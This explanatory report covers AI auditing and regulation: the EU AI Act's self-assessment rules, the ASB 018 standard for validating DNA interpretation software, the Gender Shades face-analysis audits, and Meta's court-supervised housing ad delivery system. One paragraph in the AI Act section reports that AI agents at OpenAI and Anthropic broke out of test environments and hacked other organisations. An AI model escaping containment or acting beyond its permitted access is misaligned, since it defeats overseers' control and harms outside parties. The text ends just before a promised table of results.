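Most duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Less than a month before, the European Parliament and Council postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. They explained that the standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment arrangements. Under the original date, companies would have had to guess what compliance involved.

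A provider that puts its CV tool on the market before December 2027 can keep selling it without a conformity assessment until the provider significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The exemption gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid significant design changes. A provider that discovered a bias in 2029 might hesitate to fix it properly, because a major redesign would bring the tool under the full rules.

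Some companies are probably already preparing for conformity assessment, and a few may have improved their systems as a result. But any study of the Act's effects will have to separate new systems from those that are exempt because they launched before the rules applied. Otherwise, it could wrongly count a lack of change in exempt systems as evidence that the rules failed.

### Separate rules for general-purpose models

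The Act has separate rules for models that can do many different tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. These models need no conformity assessment, notified body or CE mark. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

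Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 and developers can sign voluntarily. The European Parliament and Council note that developers can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, but that it gives no presumption of conformity.

A developer that signs the Code's safety chapter agrees to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate its model, in addition to its own tests. It can skip the outside evaluation if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable earlier one, or if it started looking for evaluators early and still found nobody qualified, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. In either case it must justify the omission to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

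The exception for similar models makes sense for minor updates, since repeating every test would waste scarce expertise. But the developer itself judges whether the models are similar, partly from its own test results. If those tests miss a new danger, the developer may wrongly conclude that it does not need the outside evaluators who could have found it.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Article 92 of the Act allows this when a developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code. This applies whether or not the developer signed the Code. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

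The first cases to test these powers concern OpenAI and Anthropic. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at both companies broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. The Commission asked the companies for information in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. No investigation had opened by 6 December. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

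It is unclear whether the Act covers the two incidents. It exempts research, and both incidents took place during testing, so some lawyers doubt that the Commission can act. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the Commission will have little power over a model that causes harm before its release, however thoroughly the Commission evaluates released models.

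### Should companies assess their own systems?

The main argument for self-assessment is that there are too few qualified assessors. In recital 125 of the Act, lawmakers cited the limited experience of existing certifiers and said that outside assessment should be restricted "at least in an initial phase". If companies sold 5,000 high-risk systems and each review took a team three months, a hundred teams could review 400 systems a year, and the last company would wait over 12 years. Fees and delays would also hurt small companies most. In addition, providers usually understand their own systems better than an outside assessor would.

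The argument against self-assessment is that it creates a conflict of interest. In Gujarat, auditors whom the factories chose and paid missed most of the violations. A company that assesses itself is even less independent.

The provider is legally responsible for its declaration and risks a fine if it is false, but the strength of this deterrent depends on how often regulators check. New York's reliance on complaints is not an encouraging precedent. If a regulator inspects one system in 100 each year and fines offenders €1 million, a company that makes a false declaration will pay €10,000 a year on average. Delaying a launch to fix a biased model could easily cost more.

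Sending every system to a notified body would not guarantee good tests. Outside auditors already review platforms under the Digital Services Act, and some checked that a setting existed without finding out whether it worked.

The Commission can extend outside assessment to hiring, credit scoring and the other listed uses, unless Parliament or the Council objects. Before doing so, it must consider how well internal control protects people and whether notified bodies have the capacity to assess more systems. Companies' own declarations are poor evidence of how well internal control works. Regulators could get better evidence by repeating the companies' tests on a random sample of self-assessed systems. This would need far fewer experts than assessing every system, and any company might be in the next sample.

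## ASB 018, a standard for validating DNA analysis software

The AI Act leaves most providers to check their own systems against standards that are still unfinished. Forensic laboratories in the United States have had a standard for a similar task, ASB 018, since 2020. It sets out how they should test DNA interpretation software before relying on it in criminal cases. The software uses statistical modelling and not everyone would call it AI, but it raises the same problem because jurors have to trust a result they cannot check. Jin and colleagues compared the text of ASB 018 with five laboratory reports and found that all five could count as compliant despite falling well short of the standard's aims.

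### What the software does

A swab from a gun or a door handle often contains DNA from several people. At each location that a laboratory examines, a person has at most two variants, called alleles. The laboratory's equipment shows which alleles are in the mixture and roughly how much of each, but not whose they are. Probabilistic genotyping software works out which combinations of people's DNA could have produced those results, and how well each combination fits. It then compares an explanation that includes the suspect with one that does not, and reports a likelihood ratio:

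Likelihood ratio = probability of the DNA results if the suspect contributed ÷ probability of the DNA results if the suspect did not

Suppose a swab from a gun contains DNA from two people. The test results would occur once in 50 times if the suspect and a stranger had touched the gun, and once in 50,000 times if two strangers had. The likelihood ratio is 0.02 ÷ 0.00002, or 1,000. A ratio above 1 supports the claim that the suspect contributed DNA, and a ratio below 1 counts against it. The probability that the suspect touched the gun also depends on the other evidence. If that evidence left 10,000 equally plausible people, including the suspect, a ratio of 1,000 would raise the suspect's probability from 0.01% to about 9%, so the ratio does not mean that the suspect is 1,000 times more likely than not to have touched the gun.

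The result also depends on the analyst. Under working instructions from NYC OCME, New York City's medical examiner, analysts decide how many people contributed to a sample before they run the software. This is difficult because people share alleles. Five people could have ten different alleles at one location, but if they share enough of them that no location shows more than eight, the sample looks like a mixture from four people.

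The leading products are STRmix and TrueAllele. STRmix's creators say that by March 2025, 91 American laboratories were using it and laboratories worldwide had used it in over 690,000 cases.

### Why courts care about validation

Validation means testing a method before using it in real cases. The software's developer does a "developmental" validation, and each laboratory then does an "internal" one with its own equipment and samples. Jin and colleagues treat internal validation as a form of audit. In ISO's terms it would be a second-party audit, since the laboratory uses the software but did not build it.

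Internal validation should show which samples a laboratory can interpret reliably, and judges have excluded evidence that fell outside that range. In *United States v. Francisco Ortiz*, a federal court in California excluded a STRmix analysis of DNA from a gun. The analyst had judged that the sample came from five people, but Criminal Legal News reports that the defence's expert, Dan Krane, gave good reasons to think it came from at least six, and that STRmix had never been validated for so many. In 2025 a federal court in New York excluded DNA from a comforter that six relatives had used, partly because of gaps in what the particular laboratory could do, according to *United States v. Tyler Scott Johnston*, a case summary from NACDL, an association of defence lawyers. The government has appealed.

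A standard can also help prosecutors. In *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson* (2023), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania counted the software's compliance with ASB standards in favour of admitting the evidence. If a poor validation can comply with the standards, such a ruling gives it undeserved credibility.

### What ASB 018 expects

ASB 018 is the *Standard for Validation of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* (2020) from the Standards Board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences (AAFS). The board's DNA committee revised a draft from a group of forensic scientists that NIST administers, and Forensic Magazine reported that the board also considers input from lawyers, academics and manufacturers. In the board's documents, "shall" marks an auditable requirement and "should" marks a recommendation.

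A laboratory's internal validation has to address four properties of the software:

- Accuracy: whether it gives the same ratio as a manual calculation or another program, for samples simple enough to compare.
- Sensitivity: whether it supports the presence of people who did contribute.
- Specificity: whether it supports the absence of people who did not.
- Precision: how much the ratio varies when someone runs the same data again.

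The test samples must represent the laboratory's real casework and include both damaged and pristine DNA. The laboratory must also evaluate the settings that analysts choose and consider the effect of entering too many or too few contributors. AAFS's *Factsheet for ANSI/ASB Standard 018, 1st Ed., 2020* gives the purpose as establishing "the range of DNA profiles upon which the program may be used effectively". The laboratory's own technical leader for DNA reviews and approves the paperwork, and no outsider has to confirm that the laboratory complies.

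### How the researchers read five audits

Jin and colleagues found five internal validation reports, over 280 pages in all, in a public repository run by an association of crime laboratory directors. All five concern STRmix. Two are from New York City's medical examiner, and the others are from Colorado, Palm Beach County in Florida, and the Maryland State Police.

The researchers first listed every relevant "shall" in the standard and gave each the most permissive reading they could, to find out how little a laboratory could do and still comply. For instance, they took "sufficient studies" to mean a test with at least two samples. All five reports passed. They then worked out from the standard and its factsheet what the board wanted audits to achieve, and compared the reports with those aims.

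When the Palm Beach and Maryland laboratories tested sensitivity and specificity, they gave the software the true number of contributors, which nobody knows in a real case. New York and Colorado used analysts' estimates. In New York's 2021 tests, analysts underestimated the number in 25 of 40 five-person samples. As a result, the software wrongly favoured the conclusion that some true contributors had not contributed. Krane's declaration in *United States v. Williams* cites a 2018 study that found a similar rate for five-person mixtures, with analysts underestimating the number in 64% of them and in every six-person mixture.

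Suppose the software is right about 98% of five-person samples when the analyst enters the correct number of people, and 80% when the analyst enters too few. A test that supplies the correct number will show 98% accuracy. If analysts make as many mistakes as New York's did, the laboratory's actual accuracy will be about 87%.

New York's report also claimed that a trained analyst would notice and correct certain odd results, but the laboratory did not test this. The analysts in Colorado's tests may not have been the laboratory's own, because a memo at the front of the report says that STRmix's developer submitted the summary and data.

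False matches are more likely when relatives contribute to a mixture, as in the comforter case. Colorado and Maryland tested mixtures of relatives' DNA. The other three reports mention only "varying" amounts of shared DNA, which is true of almost any set of mixtures. All five audits tested accuracy only on single-person samples, the easiest kind, although the standard's definition also covers simple two-person mixtures.

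Sample sizes varied widely, and no report discussed whether they were large enough. Maryland used 17 five-person mixtures to test sensitivity and specificity, while New York used 40. Even if the software had handled every one of these mixtures correctly, its failure rate on such mixtures could still be as high as about 16% based on Maryland's sample, or about 7% based on New York's, at the usual 95% confidence level. Maryland tested precision on four-person mixtures with a single sample.

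The reports rarely defined acceptable performance in advance, and none called any error unacceptable. In Maryland's tests, the false positive rate reached 1.3% and the false negative rate 16%, and the laboratory concluded that the software had performed "as expected". New York's first report described false positives as "not a failure of STRmix", and its second described some wrong results as "non-intuitive".

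None of the reports used these errors to rule out a type of sample either. Colorado advised analysts to "exhibit caution" in situations like those that had produced false negatives. New York decided to report any ratio between 0.001 and 1,000 as inconclusive. That would keep errors in that range out of court, but a false ratio of 5,000 would still count as evidence against an innocent person.

Outsiders would struggle to check much of this. New York's first report claimed that, in one experiment, people who had not contributed received very low or zero ratios. Its own charts show several false positives, but it does not give their exact values.

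### How the wording lets this happen

Much of the problem comes from a few words, which the researchers' permissive reading makes easy to see.

| Wording in ASB 018 | What could be enough to comply | What an outsider would still not know |
|---|---|---|
| "Address" accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and precision | A passage on each | What level of performance the laboratory requires |
| "Consider" a wrong number of contributors | An experiment showing that the ratio rises or falls | How often the software then gives a wrong answer |
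| Perform "sufficient" studies | A test with two samples | Why that number is enough |
| Demonstrate potential "limitations" | A claim that the samples suited the intended use | Which samples staff should not analyse |

Because the requirements are separate, a laboratory can meet both by measuring errors with the true number of contributors in one experiment and varying the number in another without measuring errors. The laboratory would not learn how often its analysts' mistakes lead to wrong answers. The standard also defines the "system" as software, or software and hardware, which leaves out the analyst.

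A laboratory under ASB 018 must validate its software, but the standard's vagueness lets it choose how much the validation will reveal. New York employers have a different kind of discretion, because they can decide whether their hiring tools need an audit at all.

The AAFS Standards Board was warned of this. In its published log of comments on the draft, one commenter wrote that laboratories could meet the standard with "wholly inadequate" studies. The board replied that the comment gave no specifics. Other commenters did give specifics. One asked for either a minimum number of samples or a rule for how a laboratory should decide that it had enough. The board answered, reasonably, that no single minimum would suit every laboratory, since one that never interprets four-person mixtures needs fewer samples. A rule would have avoided that objection, but the board instead added the requirement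 for "sufficient" studies.

Another person asked the AAFS Standards Board to restore a line from an earlier draft about establishing an acceptable amount of variation between runs. The log marks this request "Accepted", but the published standard calls only for the range of variation, not for a judgement about how much is acceptable. In the next round, the board agreed to change "should" to "shall" in the sentence about wrong numbers of contributors. This made the sentence compulsory, but the action it required was still only to "consider" the issue.

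### A requirement that a laboratory could fail

Under the present wording, a laboratory's studies must "consider the effect of overestimating and underestimating the number of contributors". A stricter version might be:

> Before testing, the laboratory shall record the highest false positive and false negative rates it will accept. Its own analysts shall estimate the number of contributors to each test sample without knowing the true number. The laboratory shall report both error rates for each estimated number of contributors. It shall not use the software in casework for any estimated number at which either rate exceeds its recorded maximum.

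An auditor could fail a laboratory for having no dated record, for telling analysts the true number of contributors, or for ignoring its own limit. If a laboratory recorded a maximum false negative rate of 10% and then measured 16% for samples that its analysts judged to have four contributors, it would have to stop using the software on such samples. The laboratory has to group results by the analysts' estimate because the true number is unknown in a real case. The tests would also have to include samples with more contributors than the laboratory plans to interpret. Otherwise they would miss the problem in Ortiz's case, where a six-person sample may have been mistaken for a five-person one.

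This version lets each laboratory set its own threshold, which is consistent with the board's point that laboratories differ. A laboratory could still choose a maximum of 40%, but it would have to write that down, and a defence lawyer could ask about it in court. Jin and colleagues similarly argue that a standard need not specify a threshold as long as it requires laboratories to set one that their software could fail to meet.

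### How much five reports can show

The repository is voluntary. The researchers expected around 100 American validation reports on STRmix to exist but found five. Laboratories that publish may be more careful than the rest, or just more open. The reports resemble one another partly because the laboratories used a template from STRmix's developers, so users of other products may do better or worse.

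Three of the reports are older than the standard, and only the Maryland report includes a claim of compliance. The study therefore cannot show how laboratories responded to ASB 018, but it does show that they could have complied without changing their practices. This is a serious weakness in a standard meant to improve those practices.

Krane and a co-author, Nathaniel Adams, often testify as experts in cases involving this software, and Krane did so for the defence in Ortiz. This gives them relevant experience but also an interest in finding fault. The reports and the standard are public, so readers can check most of the evidence. The permissive reading is more disputable, because an accreditation body might well demand more than two samples.

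The researchers' checklist also omits the requirement that laboratories derive their casework protocols from internal validation. A laboratory's protocol may set limits that do not appear in its validation report. The cases in which judges excluded evidence suggest that the tested range can act as a limit even when nobody has written one down, but only if a defence expert notices that a sample falls outside it.

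At least one organisation has had to do something new to meet the standard. The Texas Forensic Science Commission's *OSAC Registry Standard Details* lists the state's public safety laboratory in Austin as partly implementing ASB 018 from October 2023. The missing parts concerned documentation and proof of conformity, and the laboratory declared full implementation in May 2025. This suggests that the laboratory improved its records, though it may not have changed how it uses the software.

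### Revising the standard

Neither the board nor any of the four laboratories is known to have replied publicly to the study. The board decided to revise ASB 018 before the study came out, and announced the decision in its *ASB Newsletter* (2025) in September 2025. According to NIST's *OSAC Standards Bulletin* (2025), the new edition will also cover how laboratories develop and verify their protocols for casework. The revision could close the gap between finding errors and limiting use if the board requires laboratories to state which samples they will not analyse. The board's web page still lists only the 2020 edition.

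The FBI's working group on DNA methods is also drafting minimum requirements for internal validation. Cybergenetics (2025), which makes TrueAllele, objected that the draft focused on issues specific to one product rather than on general principles of reliability. The company has a commercial interest in that argument, but rules written around one product could be hard to apply to another.

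## Gender Shades and the re-audit of commercial face analysis

There is little direct evidence that audits under ASB 018 or the other standards have changed an AI system. The best-known early evidence comes from two academic studies of commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. The researchers followed no official standard and did not need the companies' permission. The results date from 2017 and 2018, and the companies have since changed or withdrawn several of the products, so the error rates are now of historical interest.

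### How the first audit worked

Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, became interested in bias in face analysis when commercial software failed to find her face in photographs or misclassified her sex, according to MIT News' *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru then tested products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a brand of the Chinese company Megvii.

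The usual test sets could not have revealed the problem. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of the people in one US government benchmark, so a product could have misclassified every one of them and still been over 95% accurate overall. The researchers therefore built their own benchmark.

1. They collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. These parliaments have many women, and the photographs are public.
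2. A dermatologist assigned each person a skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. The researchers called the first three types "lighter" and the others "darker". Darker women made up 21.3% of the benchmark, or about 270 people.
3. In April and May 2017 they submitted the photographs to each company's public interface, as a software developer would, and recorded whether it returned "male" or "female". This was black-box access.
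4. They calculated the share of wrong answers for darker women, darker men, lighter women and lighter men.

Microsoft's product classified 93.7% of the faces correctly, but it misclassified 20.8% of darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men. Error rates for darker-skinned women were 34.5% for Face++ and 34.7% for IBM. No product's error rate for lighter-skinned men exceeded 0.8%.

Nearly all the darker people in the benchmark were from Africa and nearly all the lighter ones from Europe, so worse photographs from African parliaments could have explained the gap in error rates. To check this, Buolamwini and Gebru analysed the South African photographs separately, because their quality was similar for both groups. Among the South Africans, Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker women and none of the other people.

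Skin colour may not have caused the errors. Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, changed the skin colour in photographs and found that it did not account for the accuracy gap, but that classifiers relied heavily on lip and eye make-up to identify women. *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020) adds that skin tone in the parliamentary benchmark is closely tied to hair length, which makes their effects hard to separate. These findings matter to engineers trying to fix the classifiers, but darker-skinned women got worse results regardless of the cause.

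### Results before and after publication

The researchers sent their results to the three companies in December 2017 and published them, with the companies' names, in February 2018. All three released new versions of their systems within about six months of receiving the results. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | In the first audit? | Error rate for darker women, May 2017 | Error rate for darker women, August 2018 | Error rate for all faces, August 2018 |
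|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

The improvements were far too large to be due to chance. The sample included about 270 darker-skinned women, so Microsoft's original error rate of 20.8% for this group had a margin of error of about five percentage points. That rate fell by 19 points.

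### Whether the audit caused the improvement

The re-audit is a kind of natural experiment, in which events rather than the researchers determine who receives a treatment. The treatment was public criticism, and Amazon and Kairos served as the comparison group. Nobody had tested those two companies in 2017, so there is no evidence on whether they improved. University course slides from Penn HCI nonetheless state that the companies the researchers contacted improved and the others did not.

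The average error rate for darker women at the three named companies fell from 30.0% to 7.5%, a drop of 22.5 points. Amazon and Kairos averaged 26.9% in August 2018, but their earlier error rates are missing. If they had also started at 30.0%, they improved by only three points, and the audit might explain the other 19 or so points of the named companies' drop. For general progress to explain the whole drop, Amazon and Kairos would have had to start at about 49%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. That seems unlikely, so the named companies probably improved faster.

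The audited companies may have improved for other reasons. The sample is also very small. If three of the five companies had been chosen at random and the audit had no effect, those three would still have had the three lowest error rates one time in ten. Raji and Buolamwini also did not choose the comparison companies at random. They picked Amazon because it was selling face recognition to the police, and Kairos because it had publicly discussed the first audit. Kairos therefore already knew about the audit, which could make the audit's effect look smaller than it was. Buolamwini was also measuring the impact of her own work.

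The companies' own accounts differ. When Microsoft announced its new version in June 2018, it said the update addressed recent concerns about accuracy across skin tones. It had expanded its training data, collected new data with attention to skin tone, gender and age, and improved the classifier. Ruchir Puri, chief architect of IBM's Watson AI system, told MIT News in February 2018 that IBM had been working on its new model for eight or nine months and that it "isn't specifically a response to" Buolamwini's paper. By his account, IBM started about six months before it saw the results. IBM did test the new model against her benchmark, so the audit may have influenced the final version. The evidence that the audit led to the improvements is strongest for Microsoft. Face++ improved the most but said little in public, at least in English.

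Another possible explanation is that the companies tuned their products to these particular faces. Raji and Buolamwini had not shared the benchmark, but anyone could have rebuilt most of it from the parliaments' websites. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) provides the best evidence against this explanation. It tested Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai in October 2019 on photographs of 80 celebrities. The gap in accuracy at guessing sex between the best and worst groups was 0.25 percentage points at Microsoft and 0.5 at Amazon, both of which had been publicly criticised by then. It was 19.1 points at Clarifai, which no published audit had covered.

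When the same test had the products guess age instead of sex, the gap was about 29 points at both Microsoft and Amazon. Raji and colleagues suggest that companies may fix only the tasks that auditors publicly test. This remains a suspicion, because there are no earlier figures for age and age is harder to guess. But the age gap fits the view that the audit directed the companies' efforts, since general progress in face analysis would probably have helped with age too.

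### Amazon's objections

Amazon was the only company to attack the research at length. *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, a January 2019 post by Amazon's cloud division, AWS, made four main objections.

- Guessing someone's sex is "facial analysis", a different technology from the "facial recognition" that police use to match faces. ITIF's *Note to Press* (2019), from a technology think tank, supported Amazon on this.
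- The researchers had not stated a confidence threshold, meaning how sure the software must be before a user accepts its answer.
- They had tested an outdated version, since Amazon had made significant improvements in November 2018.
- Amazon's own test on over 12,000 images, with equal numbers of men and women from six ethnic groups, found no significant differences between the groups.

Amazon was right that a 31% error rate in guessing sex does not mean that 31% of police matches are wrong. But the wider worry about racial bias in face matching was justified. In 2019 NIST tested 189 face-matching algorithms and found that false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

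The argument about thresholds is weaker than it looks, because a company can report a lower error rate by leaving out its product's less confident answers. Suppose a product misclassifies 30 of 100 darker women, but is at least 99% confident about 50 of them and wrong about only one of those 50. A company that counts only the confident answers can report an error rate of 2%, but its customers get no usable answer for the other half. Biometric Update reported IBM's claim to have cut its error rate nearly tenfold, while the re-audit found that the rate for darker women had only halved. Raji and Buolamwini attribute the difference to IBM counting only answers above 99% confidence.

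The complaint about the outdated version is fair but does little to discredit the re-audit, which dated its results to August 2018. However, Amazon made its November improvements before the re-audit appeared, so the publication of Amazon's error rates cannot have prompted them, although the first audit might have. AI researchers replied to Amazon's test in an open letter, quoted by DevClass, that ethnicity "cannot be used as a proxy for skin type". People whom a company labels African American vary widely in skin colour, so a sample of them could contain few of the darkest faces, on which the original products had done worst.

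Metz and Singer report in *AI experts question Amazon’s facial-recognition technology* that at least 25 prominent researchers signed the letter, which also asked Amazon to stop selling the technology to police.

### Products the companies withdrew

In June 2020, during the racial justice protests in the United States, IBM left the face recognition market. Amazon suspended police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to the police until Congress regulated the technology. Campaigners and legislators had been able to cite the audits as evidence for two years, but the timing suggests that the protests were the immediate cause of the companies' decisions.

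Microsoft had come closest to closing the gap in guessing sex. In 2022 it retired the features that guessed people's sex and emotions, and began to require customers to apply for access to face matching, as Elivanova (2025) describes in *Privacy in Responsible AI*. It cited privacy, possible misuse and the lack of scientific agreement about emotions.

Raji and colleagues had raised a similar concern about their own field. Software that assigns everyone a sex can harm transgender people even when its error rates are equal, and an audit that rewards accuracy may make classifying people by sex seem legitimate. Attempts to fix these systems can also cause harm, as when IBM assembled a more diverse set of faces from Flickr photographs without the consent of the people in them.

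### Error gaps in recent tests

Face recognition has become much more accurate since 2018, but differences between groups remain. In *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology*, Knott, Serna and colleagues (2025) tested how accurately five cloud services, including Amazon's and Face++'s, identify whether two photographs show the same person. The services were less accurate for Asian women in particular. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that NIST's latest results for the same task also show persistent demographic disparities.

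These tests measure a different task, so they cannot show whether the improvements after Gender Shades lasted. They are evidence, though, that a gap can persist in an industry that has known about the problem for years.

### Why this audit was possible

Buolamwini and Gebru had advantages that other auditors lack. Anyone could send photographs to the products, get an immediate answer and check whether it was correct. Nobody outside an employer can test most hiring software this way, and a social media feed has no single correct answer to compare with what a user sees.

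The measure was also simple enough that a reader needs no training to see that an error rate of 34.7% is worse than one of 0.8%. Bias in face matching is harder to summarise because reasonable measures can disagree. Suppose one system falsely matches 1 in a million pairs of white faces and 10 in a million pairs of black faces, while another falsely matches 1% and 2%. The disparity is tenfold in the first system and only twofold in the second, but the second produces far more extra false matches for black people. *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) describes research by the testing company Fime and academic partners which concluded that no single measure can reliably assess such bias. *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends* (Singal, 2026) reports that NIST's ranking of the best age-estimation software also changes with the demographic group, image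 resolution and age threshold.

Naming three competitors at once probably helped too, since an anonymous audit with the same error rates would have put little pressure on any of them. A company that did nothing after a rival fixed the problem would look worse each month, and Face++ released its new version one day after Microsoft. The New York Times covered the results on publication, so customers heard about them. The researchers had given the companies about seven weeks' notice, much as security researchers do before they disclose a software flaw.

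### Barriers to testing without consent

An outsider would find it harder to repeat the 2017 audit today. Microsoft no longer offers the feature, and testers who want to use its face matching must first tell the company why and get its approval. Auditors who use a product in ways it wasn't advertised for may also violate its terms of service or, in the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

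Suitable photographs are also hard to obtain. Knott and colleagues point out that new test sets raise privacy and copyright concerns, and that many countries prohibit storing biometric data that can identify people. Published test sets tend to end up in companies' training data, which makes the products look better than they are. Labelling also takes a lot of time, and the researchers spent about 200 hours checking their images by hand.

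NIST avoids many of these problems because it has access to millions of government photographs and keeps its test sets secret. But companies choose whether to submit their software, and NIST does not test cloud services. Amazon made the same point in 2019, saying that nobody could download its product and test it elsewhere. NIST's results may therefore not describe the service that a customer buys.

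Knott and colleagues developed a cheaper way to audit face recognition services. They search the web for recent photographs of named people, such as Olympic athletes, and send pairs of these photographs to several services without storing them. Some of the photographs will show somebody else, so the method finds the largest group of faces that the services agree belong to one person and assumes that this is the person named. It then counts how often each service gets a pair wrong. The error rates closely matched those calculated from hand-checked labels.

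If all the services confuse the same two women, the method may treat them as one person and miss the error, which is a particular problem when measuring bias. The photographs show athletes and celebrities, who are easier to find online than the people most likely to appear in a police search. The researchers also still depended on the companies for access. They paid to use four of the services, and Verigram let them use the fifth for free.

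## Court-ordered verification of Meta's housing advertisements

A 2022 settlement with the US government required Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to change the software that decides who sees housing advertisements, meet numerical targets by set dates, and let an outside firm check the results every four months. By contrast, no court or regulator ordered Microsoft, IBM or Face++ to fix the errors that Gender Shades exposed. Independent researchers later confirmed that Meta's new system evened out audiences by race, but also found that advertisements reached fewer people for the same money.

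### How Facebook skewed audiences by itself

An advertiser on Facebook chooses an audience, such as all adults near Chicago. Each time someone in that audience could see an advertisement, Facebook runs an automatic auction among the advertisers who want to reach that person, and favours advertisements it considers relevant to them. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) tested whether this auction could skew who sees an advertisement even if the advertiser had not asked for it.

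The researchers spent over $8,500 on hundreds of advertisements, keeping the targeting identical while varying the budget, text or image. Identical advertisements reached audiences that were over 55% male on very low budgets and under 45% male on high ones, presumably because other advertisers bid more for women. Content had a larger effect. Advertisements about bodybuilding reached audiences that were over 80% men, and ones about cosmetics reached audiences that were over 90% women.

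To test whether users' reactions caused the difference in audiences, the researchers made stereotypically male and female images almost transparent, so that people saw only a white square. Facebook still delivered the two sets to different audiences. Its software had apparently classified the images and predicted who would be interested before anyone responded.

The researchers then advertised real jobs and homes. With the same targeting, the audience was 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for jobs at taxi companies. The audience for some housing advertisements was over 72% Black, while for others it was about 51% Black. These were the most extreme results from a small set of advertisements, so they do not show how skewed the audience was for the average housing advertisement.

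The Department of Housing and Urban Development had charged Facebook with housing discrimination shortly before the study. Facebook had replied that there was "no evidence" that its delivery system discriminated, but the study provided some evidence that it did.

### What the settlement required

The Justice Department sued Meta on 21 June 2022 and filed a settlement the same day. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay a $115,054 penalty and to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS). The system had to bring the mix of sexes and estimated races among people who saw a housing advertisement closer to the mix in the audience the advertiser had chosen.

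The two sides still had to agree on how much closer. If they had failed, the settlement would have lapsed and the government could have resumed its case. They agreed in January 2023, which extended the settlement to 27 June 2026.

The targets use a measure called variance, the share of an advertisement's impressions (the times it appears on someone's screen) that would have to move between groups to match the chosen audience. By the end of April 2023, 72.2% of housing advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions had to have a variance by race of 10% or less. The requirement rose to 76.1% by the end of August and 81.0% by the end of December, where it stayed. The targets for sex were higher, and separate targets applied to a 5% variance and to all advertisements with at least 300 impressions.

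Meta proposed and paid the reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, but the government had to consent to the choice. The reviewer was not allowed to have worked for either side on the case. If Meta refused to provide data that the reviewer considered necessary, a judge could settle the dispute. If Meta missed a target, it had to explain why and what it would do about it. After two misses in a row, either side could begin a process that led to the judge, who could impose any remedy the law allowed. This was the first time a court had overseen how Meta targeted and delivered advertisements, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*.

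### How the system works

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, describe the process, which has roughly four steps.

1. Meta identifies the eligible audience, meaning everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any advertisement on its platforms in the past 30 days. It works out each group's share of those impressions, so a person who saw 300 advertisements counts three times as much as one who saw 100.
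2. It takes each user's sex from their profile. It estimates race from surname and ZIP code, so someone called Garcia in a mostly Hispanic area would probably count as Hispanic. It adds random noise to the race totals to protect privacy.
3. Once the advertisement is running, Meta calculates each group's share of the impressions so far. The variance is half the sum of the differences between these shares and the ones from step 1.
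4. A machine-learning model raises or lowers the advertiser's bid for each possible viewer. The model receives the latest variance and a numerical summary of the viewer, but not the viewer's race or sex, and predicts which change will reduce the variance.

Suppose a landlord advertises a flat to adults in one city, and the advertisement starts off reaching too many white users.

| | Eligible audience | First 1,000 impressions | All 2,000 impressions |
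|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 30% | 16% | 26% |
| Hispanic | 20% | 18% | 19% |
| White | 40% | 56% | 45% |
| Other | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Variance | | 16% | 5% |

After 1,000 impressions, the differences are 14, 2, 16 and 0 points, so the variance is 32 ÷ 2, or 16%. The system now has to win more of the auctions to show the advertisement to Black users. In each auction, Meta multiplies the bid by the estimated chance that the user will respond, then adds a score for quality. If the landlord's bid for one woman is $2, her chance of clicking is 2% and the quality score is worth one cent, the total is five cents, and a rival advertisement with a total of six cents wins. If the system multiplies the bid by 1.5, which the landlord never finds out, the total rises to seven cents and the woman sees the landlord's advertisement. By 2,000 impressions the variance is down to 5%, and the advertisement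 counts towards both race targets.

### What the reviewer reported

The table gives the results for advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions, from the March and October editions of Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

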